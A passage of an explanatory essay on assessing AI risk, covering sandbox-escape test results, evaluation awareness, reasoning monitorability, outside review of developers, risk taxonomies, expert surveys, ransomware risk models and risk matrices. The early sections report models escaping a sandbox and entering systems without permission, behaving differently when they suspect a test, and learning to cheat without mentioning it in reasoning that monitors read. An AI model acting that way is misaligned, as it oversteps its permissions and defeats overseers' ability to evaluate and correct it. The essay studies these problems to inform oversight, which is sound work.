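People disagree about how to interpret these incidents. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, including that it told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that account. A configuration mistake can explain why the models had a way out, but not why they went on to enter systems they had no permission to use. A surety analyst would record the failed barrier and the unauthorised action separately, because repairing the barrier doesn't correct the behaviour.

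### When models recognise tests

A general-purpose model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because it can detect signs that it is being tested and respond to them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A strong link in a nuclear weapon, by contrast, behaves the same way in a laboratory fire as in a real one at the same temperature.

Anthropic tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping, so the right response was usually to leave the task unfinished. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside:

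| Model | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This looks like a large improvement. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

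Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised half the scenarios as tests and always stayed inside the sandbox in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean it went outside in 6.2% of the others. If it recognised 90% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 31%, which is worse than Mythos 5.1's overall result. These recognition rates are invented, and a model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test. But we can't interpret the 3.1% without knowing how much suspicion of being tested affected the model's behaviour.

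More scenarios of the same kind would make the 3.1% more precise but no more relevant to real use. Anthropic therefore also examines records of internal use, monitors training, brings in outside testers and studies the network's internal activity. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether a model recognises tests and setting limits beyond which work must stop. A limit would help, but a developer could meet it by training the model not to mention its suspicions, which would only hide the problem.

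### When written reasoning stops being informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes that it will cheat, a monitor can detect the plan without analysing the network's weights. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalises any mention of cheating, the model can improve its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Someone who sees only the reasoning cannot tell which happened. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning.

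Detectors that read a model's internal activity offer another check, because they don't depend on what the model writes. However, they may miss kinds of misbehaviour that their designers gave them no examples of. Records of the model's actions are firmer evidence, but they may arrive too late to prevent harm.

Evaluation awareness is also harder to study when a model's written reasoning is uninformative. When a model writes that it suspects a test, researchers can set that result aside or examine it more closely. If it stopped writing this, the tests would appear more reliable even if it suspected them just as often. A safety case would then need evidence that the written reasoning still reflects what the model is doing.

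### Critics and defenders

Thezvi argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. Thezvi thinks most of these decisions have been good, but that the method may not catch a dangerous jump in ability in advance. Thezvi also reports that Calvin criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks.

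GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favorable to the change. It argues that, on balance, a company that is honest about its constraints is preferable to one that retains commitments it won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. An honest policy gives outsiders better information but fewer commitments to hold the company to.

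Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for these models "nascent" and note that a safety case applies to a given context. The SMIRK braking system had one context, a simulated rural road in daylight. A general-purpose model is also harder to cover because it has millions of users, and nobody can list everything they will ask it to do. Developers avoid this problem by arguing only about a few catastrophic outcomes, leaving ordinary harms to other policies.

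The best argument for safety cases is that they let critics dispute a particular step. When METR examined Anthropic's August report, it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but questioned the claim about the research threshold. METR would have had much less to examine if Anthropic had given only a general assurance that the models were safe.

### Who checks the developers

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their findings, including any disagreement. Since Anthropic based its November announcement on future models, it is unclear whether any current model triggers this rule. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers and can also request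 a public or private review.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the company's August report. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had reported an acceleration factor of less than two. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time.

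Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

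Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Six technology companies signed the accord in September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

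Existing legal duties may also not cover some of the most dangerous work. OpenAI's governance framework for Californian and European rules applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases involving attempts to get around oversight. The Hugging Face incident began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would press Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and support state laws in the meantime. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI development. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's plan would let regulators block a company from releasing a model, and even from training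 it or using it internally.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. For now, companies make such decisions themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of its scaling policy normally have the final word on a risk report, and an outside reviewer who disagrees can publish the objection but cannot stop the model.

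## How the risks of AI are listed and estimated today

Capability thresholds cover a few extreme dangers, and they don't measure how much harm to expect from a model that crosses one. To cover a wider range of AI risks, people sort them into categories, attach legal duties to them, or estimate how likely and how bad each harm would be.

The table compares the approaches on the same four questions. It separates two kinds of estimate, expert ratings of broad risks and models of particular scenarios.

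| Approach | Is the list complete? | Do the categories overlap? | Are likelihood and severity separate? | Can we check the result against events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Nearly, for dangers that somebody has already described | Yes | It gives neither | Only by finding an event that fits no category |
| Legal tiers | No, they cover chosen uses and a few risks of large models | Somewhat | No, a tier combines them | Hardly |
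| Expert ratings | As complete as the classification the experts use | Yes | Partly | Yes, but only after years |
| Scenario models | No, they cover chosen scenarios | Less | Yes | In part, one step at a time |

### Sorting risks into categories

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain a public database called the AI Risk Repository. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that proposed general classifications of AI risks. They found 17,288 records, used software to help decide when to stop screening them, and read 91 documents in full. They kept 43 of these and later added 31 that experts recommended.

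MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reports that the first version of the database contained over 700 risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 from 74 documents. These totals count entries rather than kinds of danger, so ten documents that mention privacy would add at least ten to the total.

Slattery and colleagues sort the entries in two ways. Their causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Their domain scheme has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

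| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment, hate speech |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False answers, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance, loss of autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Inequality, concentrated power, races between developers |
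| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Unreliable systems, systems that pursue their own goals |

For example, if a criminal uses a chatbot to write scam emails, the cause is human, intentional and after deployment, and the domain is misuse. If a loan program rejects good applicants from one ethnic group, the cause is an AI system, the harm is unintentional, and the domain is discrimination.

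The average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, so a company that relied on a single document could easily miss some risks. How often people write about a risk is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Only 7% of the documents covered risks from several AI agents interacting, and only 13% of the entries concerned harm before deployment. The attack on Hugging Face involved both, since hundreds of agents cooperated during a test of an unreleased model.

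The domains also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under "weapons" or "dangerous capabilities", and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent readers would sort new risks the same way. The database does not record how likely or severe any risk is.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs a tracker that classifies reported incidents by risk domain. The tracker helps show which predicted harms have already happened, but according to its guide, users should keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks. A domain may have few reports because it is safe or because victims don't know that AI harmed them. For example, someone unfairly rejected by a loan program may never find out why.

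The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), an expert review of the evidence, uses three broader groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. Three groups are easier to take in than a list of 1,725 entries, but an analyst would have to divide them much further before estimating any risk.

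### What was missing in 2006

Most of the eleven risks that Peercy and colleagues listed in 2006, including privacy, reliability, equity and dependency, have a close match in the MIT scheme. Hype and religious objections do not have subdomains of their own. The 2006 list had no heading for environmental harm, races between developers or groups of interacting agents.

The most important missing risk was that a system might itself pursue an unwanted goal. The MIT scheme has a separate subdomain for this risk, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

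This risk doesn't fit under reliability, where the 2006 study might have put it, because reliability is about whether a system achieves its goal, and a system may achieve an unwanted goal very well. Backup power and redundant parts make an unreliable system safer, but they could make a system with an unwanted goal harder to stop.

### Legal tiers in the European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) sorts AI mainly by use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed as AI. The Act adds few or no duties for most other uses.

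General-purpose models have separate rules, which are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, names four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material take effect on 2 December 2026.

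A legal tier determines what a company must do, which neither a classification nor a probability can, but it is a very coarse measure of risk. A hiring program is in the same tier whether it screens 50 people a year or five million, and whether it was tested carefully or carelessly. The two sets of rules can also apply to the same product, as when a company builds hiring software on a general-purpose model.

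It is hard to see what event could show that a tier is wrong. If hiring programs classed as high-risk caused no known harm for ten years, the tier might have been too strict, or the duties it imposed might have prevented the harm.

### Asking experts how bad each risk could be

When there are too few past events to calculate a rate, researchers often ask experts for their judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 MIT subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

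The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
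| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | At least $100 billion |

The table below lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The first two columns of results are for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks. The last is for a scenario in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

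| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

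Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Even with practical efforts, they gave every risk at least 5%.

The ranking is much less certain than these figures suggest. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The average also mixes likelihood with severity. A risk scores 3 if an expert is sure that the harm will be substantial, but also if the expert gives even odds to negligible harm and catastrophe, because (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The expected loss is at most $100 million in the first case and at least $50 billion in the second. Peercy and colleagues warned against this kind of arithmetic on ratings in 2008.

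The chance of catastrophe is more informative, but "catastrophe" covers very different events. Equating a $100 billion loss with a million deaths would value each life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined different harms for the same risk. A 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks could therefore mostly reflect the chance of expensive computer crime.

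The intervals describe uncertainty about the group's average, so they greatly understate how much individual experts disagreed. If all 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 29 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, many must have answered well below the average of 21%, and some far above it. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the chances of extreme outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and concentrated power.

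The order changed when all the experts could choose three top concerns from the whole list. The risk of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose it. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity.

The experts who volunteered for the survey may also have been more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records did. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, so the results may not represent experts elsewhere.

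Combining the 18 probabilities as if the catastrophes were independent would be a mistake, because one event, such as a war in which countries use AI weapons, could count under several headings. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be only about 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk.

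We can still add the probabilities to get the expected number of catastrophes, whether or not the catastrophes are related. The experts put 18 risks at 10% or more and another six at 5% or more, so by their estimates the expected number by 2030 is at least 2.1. If none of the 24 risks has caused a catastrophe by then, that will be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. It won't be conclusive, because related catastrophes tend to happen together or not at all, and new safeguards might have prevented some.

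### Estimating risk in bands

Engineers usually assess nuclear power stations with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they estimate the probability of each step leading to an accident instead of directly estimating one overall probability. An analyst might start with a broken pipe, estimate how likely each safety system is to respond, and multiply the probabilities along the path to a damaged reactor core.

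*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI. Assessors start from aspects of a system, such as its abilities and knowledge, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions, and estimate likelihood and severity separately.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that ordinary fault trees can be inadequate for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network in this way. A capable AI system may also fail in a way that is not in the tree.

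They therefore recommend broad bands, such as factors of ten, instead of precise probabilities. An assessor who couldn't defend an estimate of 3% might be able to defend "between 1% and 10%". The drawback is that multiplying bands produces a wider one. If an accident needs three steps in a row and each has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000. This range may be too wide to settle a decision, but it accurately reflects what is known if nobody can narrow the bands for the individual steps.

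Governments use a simpler version for other dangers. The UK's National Risk Register places threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes.

### Following a ransomware attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In one, a moderately capable group attacks small businesses with ransomware. The attackers get in through internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the victim's files, and demand money to unlock the files and keep the data secret.

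The model calculates the expected loss in a year from four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 20% | 30% |
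| Run malicious code | 60% | 75% |
| Reach other computers | 50% | 60% |
| Copy out the data | 70% | 75% |
| Encrypt the files | 50% | 60% |
| **Chance that the whole attack succeeds** | **2.1%** | **6.1%** |
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 50 | 60 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| **Expected loss in a year** | **$21 million** | **$96 million** |

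AI raises no factor by more than half, but the expected loss is more than four times as high because the increases multiply. Each percentage in the first five rows is conditional on the attackers having completed the previous step, so the percentages can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent.

For the column without AI, Murray and colleagues used records from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and had a specialist check each model. The records are patchy because criminals rarely publish their failures and companies may hide successful attacks to protect their reputations.

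For the column with AI, they linked each factor to either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. An expert considered an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimated how often attackers using it would complete a particular step. The expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range.

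Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached gave estimates for the small-business ransomware model. They discussed their differences and then estimated again. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of losses, much like Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves.

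### How wide the results are

The human experts' distribution for ransomware was so lopsided that its average was above the middle half of the results. A few very large losses can do this. If nine people estimate $10 million and a tenth estimates $1 billion, the average is $109 million, more than ten times what the first nine expected.

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Who fills in the model can therefore affect the estimated risk more than the difference between two levels of AI ability does.

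The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the reductions arose partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because these experts gave narrower ranges than the original data.

To see how a narrower range can lower the average, take the formula that the researchers used for quantities:

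average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest values without AI are 5, 10 and 100, for an average of about 24. An estimator who thinks AI will slightly help the attackers then raises the most likely value to 11, but gives a range of only 9 to 13. The average falls to 11, so AI appears to cut the risk by more than half, although the estimator thought it would help the attackers.

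Some of the answers were also inconsistent. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve harder tasks as well as all the easier ones. One human expert gave a value one third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

### Whether the numbers help

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this work as in its infancy. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but they defend publishing them because experts can then find out exactly where they disagree. For example, two people who argue about whether AI makes ransomware a "high" risk may discover that they agree about every step of the attack and differ only on how many new criminals will try it. They can then look for evidence on that question.

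Another argument is that a capability threshold does not measure risk, so it cannot show how much a safeguard reduces risk. A quantitative risk model at least allows an estimate of that reduction. Building a risk model can also help analysts before they have any numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the process makes assumptions explicit and reveals missing evidence and bottlenecks in an attack.

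The main objection is false precision. For example, the largest increase with the AI of October 2025 was in the phishing model. This may well be right, since AI is good at writing personalised emails. But neither benchmark tests phishing, and the estimates came from simulated experts, so there is very little evidence for the size of the increase, even though it looks the same on a chart as a figure from police records.

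The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system without working safeguards, and they do not account for better defences. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out physical and psychological harm lowers them. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

I would not treat this as a reason to go back to words such as "high" and "low", which hide the same guesses.

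Wide ranges are better, provided people quote the range and its source along with the average. Analysts can also test parts of a model without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, security companies could compare the predicted chance of a break-in with what they see in real attacks, and correct that part of the model even if the total risk remains uncertain.

Better data would not help with scenarios that the models leave out. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and all nine of their models begin with a human attacker who uses AI as a tool. None of the models covers the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents themselves broke in during a test. An analyst could add a tenth model for such cases, but would have only a handful of known incidents from which to estimate how often they happen.

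## Turning risk estimates into an order of mitigations

A company that has estimated its risks still has to decide how to spend its safety budget. In 2008, Peercy and colleagues left open how to make that decision.

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives three to eight bands as typical for each side. An analyst puts each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or label gives the risk's priority. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* notes that some organisations use the results to decide which hazards to correct first and whether a hazard has become tolerable.

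### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* gives the example of an oil company whose top band is "losses above $20 million". A $50 billion loss, roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP, would share that band with a $21 million loss.

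A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably count as frequent. The one-ounce leak has "negligible" severity, so it is rated medium, and the ten-pound leak is at least "marginal", so it is rated high. But the one-ounce leak loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the other.

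An analyst could avoid this mistake by rating the fuel lost per week instead of the fuel lost each time. But better definitions can't remove every reversal, as Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. If risk means probability times impact, risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a more likely event must do less damage to pose the same risk. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

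Cox therefore asked only for minimum standards. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, and a small change should not move a risk from bottom to top without passing through the middle category. For a three-by-three matrix, only one colour scheme meets these conditions: green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell, and yellow elsewhere.

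Even this matrix can rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal bands. A risk with a probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.95 is green, and its size is 0.285. A risk with a probability and impact of 0.35 is yellow, but its size is only about 0.12.

The results are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning more harmful events are less likely. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) says to expect this in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, partly because organisations have already worked to make serious events rare. Cox's example is a two-by-two matrix where the likelihood and severity of every risk add up to the same total. The table uses a total of 0.75 and divides "low" from "high" at 0.5.

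| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | Low | 0.14 |

On this line, every risk rated medium is smaller than 0.125 and every risk rated low is larger. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a medium risk and a low one would therefore give the wrong answer every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

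Some organisations number the probability and consequence bands and multiply the two numbers, but the resulting order can depend on whether high or low numbers are worse. On scales from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, a very unlikely disaster might score 1 for probability and 5 for consequence, and a less serious event 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the less serious event comes first. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the same two risks score 5 × 1 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12, and the disaster comes first because its product is lower. In the research that JPT summarises, five of 30 oil industry papers used scales on which low numbers were worse.

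### What the defenders say

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections and contaminants in Canadian blood donations. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix did not put any of the 12 in the wrong order. However, its green category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found a reversal only after they added hypothetical infections that fitted the same pattern. They recommended using risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them. This is evidence that the worst case isn't inevitable, although it comes from one dataset that contained no high risks.

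Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who also helped build a commercial risk assessment product, defends matrices on more practical grounds. In *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017), he argues that a matrix helps people discuss risks and find the ones that need attention. If two risks are both near the top, it matters little which is third and which is fourth. In *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023), he adds that critics often choose badly designed matrices and vague risks. "Sabotage", for example, covers many events with different causes and consequences, so no method could rate it well.

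Talbot also says that choosing safeguards is a separate step after the matrix. His example is a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The risk that somebody will slip is low, but a plumber is so cheap that the company should fix the pipe anyway. Talbot agrees here with Cox, who wrote that organisations can't allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories. Their remaining disagreement is about whether people really treat the matrix as only one step.

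There is some evidence that colour-coding risks biases people's choice of mitigations. In experiments described in a leaflet from the Winton Centre at Cambridge, people preferred mitigations that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. If the boundary between two colours is at 10%, a manager with this bias might pay to reduce one probability from 11% to 9% instead of reducing another from 40% to 15%.

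A boundary can also have large financial effects. Krisper describes a car safety standard in which a hazard's rating determines how demanding the development work must be. Moving a borderline hazard down one level from the strictest can halve that work. Part of the rating depends on whether a driving situation happens "a few times a year" or "once a month or more often". If it happens eight times a year, engineers could argue for either.

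The evidence for the benefits of risk matrices is weaker than their popularity suggests. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, which found that matrices were not always better than text. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* cites research in which different people using matrices reached vastly different evaluations. Talbot notes that many successful organisations use matrices, but unsuccessful ones may use them just as often.

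### Ranking what a safeguard achieves

Better risk estimates would not be enough to rank mitigations. Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. Its managers estimate three risks for the coming year and find one mitigation for each. The figures are invented.

| | A. Wrong refunds | B. Theft of customer data | C. Long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
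| Loss | $2 million | $60 million | $3 million |
| **Expected loss** | **$1 million** | **$600,000** | **$300,000** |
| Mitigation | Checks by staff | Restricted access to data | Backup system |
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Share of the risk removed | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Reduction in expected loss | $200,000 | $480,000 | $150,000 |
| **Reduction per $100,000 spent** | **$200,000** | **$480,000** | **$600,000** |

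The risks rank A, B, C by expected loss, but their mitigations rank C, B, A by how much they reduce that loss for the money spent. Staff checks prevent only a fifth of wrong refunds (A), which are the largest risk. The backup ranks first because it is cheap and works fairly well, even though an outage (C) is the smallest risk.

With a budget of $125,000, a manager who starts with the largest risk would buy the staff checks and then have just enough left for the backup. Together, these reduce the expected loss by $350,000. Restricted access and the backup together cost the same amount and reduce it by $630,000, so the manager's choice achieves about 56% of the possible reduction.

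*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) reports similar results from simulations. Choosing mitigations by simple measures of risk size achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction, while choosing by reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. The example shows why with a budget of $100,000. Buying the backup first saves only $150,000 and leaves too little for anything else, while restricted access alone would save $480,000.

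The same distinction applies to governments. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the size of environmental threats with the resources it gave to each. The agency wasn't spending mainly on what its staff considered the largest risks. This was a good reason to review the budget, but it doesn't prove that the money was misallocated, because some large risks are very expensive to reduce. The AI experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also ranked risks, so a government using their ranking would still need to know what each policy costs and achieves.

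### When to buy information first

The company has plenty of refunds to count but has never had a major data theft. Its managers might reasonably believe that the probability of a theft is anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.05. If *p* is the probability, restricted access reduces the expected loss, in millions of dollars, by:

0.8 × 60 × *p* = 48*p*

The mitigation costs $100,000, so this is also its reduction per $100,000. It ranks above the staff checks when 48*p* exceeds 0.2, and above the backup when 48*p* exceeds 0.6.

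| Probability of theft | Reduction per $100,000 | Order of mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $4,800 | C, A, B |
| About 0.0042 | $200,000 | C, then A and B tied |
| 0.01 | $480,000 | C, B, A |
| 0.0125 | $600,000 | B and C tied, then A |
| 0.05 | $2.4 million | B, C, A |

Restricted access moves from last place to first within the range the managers consider plausible. A single point on a matrix would hide this. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews ways of drawing the uncertainty on the diagram, which would at least show the managers that the order could change.

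They could also pay for a study of how likely a theft is, but it is worth buying only if its result might change what they do. If they were already sure the probability was between 0.005 and 0.012, for example, the order would be C, B, A anywhere in that range, and a more exact figure would not change it.

Even a change in the order may not change what the company buys. With $125,000, it can afford the backup and one of the other two mitigations. It will buy the backup even if the probability is above 0.0125, where restricted access overtakes it. The company therefore only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.0042, where restricted access becomes a better purchase than staff checks.

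To calculate what an answer is worth, suppose there is an 80% chance that the true probability is 0.0001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.05. The average is still about 0.01. Without a study, the managers should choose restricted access, which reduces the expected loss by about $484,000. If a perfect study told them the true probability, they would buy staff checks in the first case and restricted access in the second:

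0.8 × $200,000 + 0.2 × $2,400,000 = $640,000

The study would improve the expected result by about $156,000. Decision analysts call this improvement the value of information, and it is the most the company should pay for the study, assuming the money doesn't come out of the safety budget.

A real study would sometimes be wrong. If this one gave the right answer 90% of the time, it would be worth about $97,000. At 70%, it would be worth nothing, because the managers would restrict access whatever it found. Even after a reassuring result, there would still be nearly a 10% chance that the probability was 0.05, which is enough to make restricted access the better choice.

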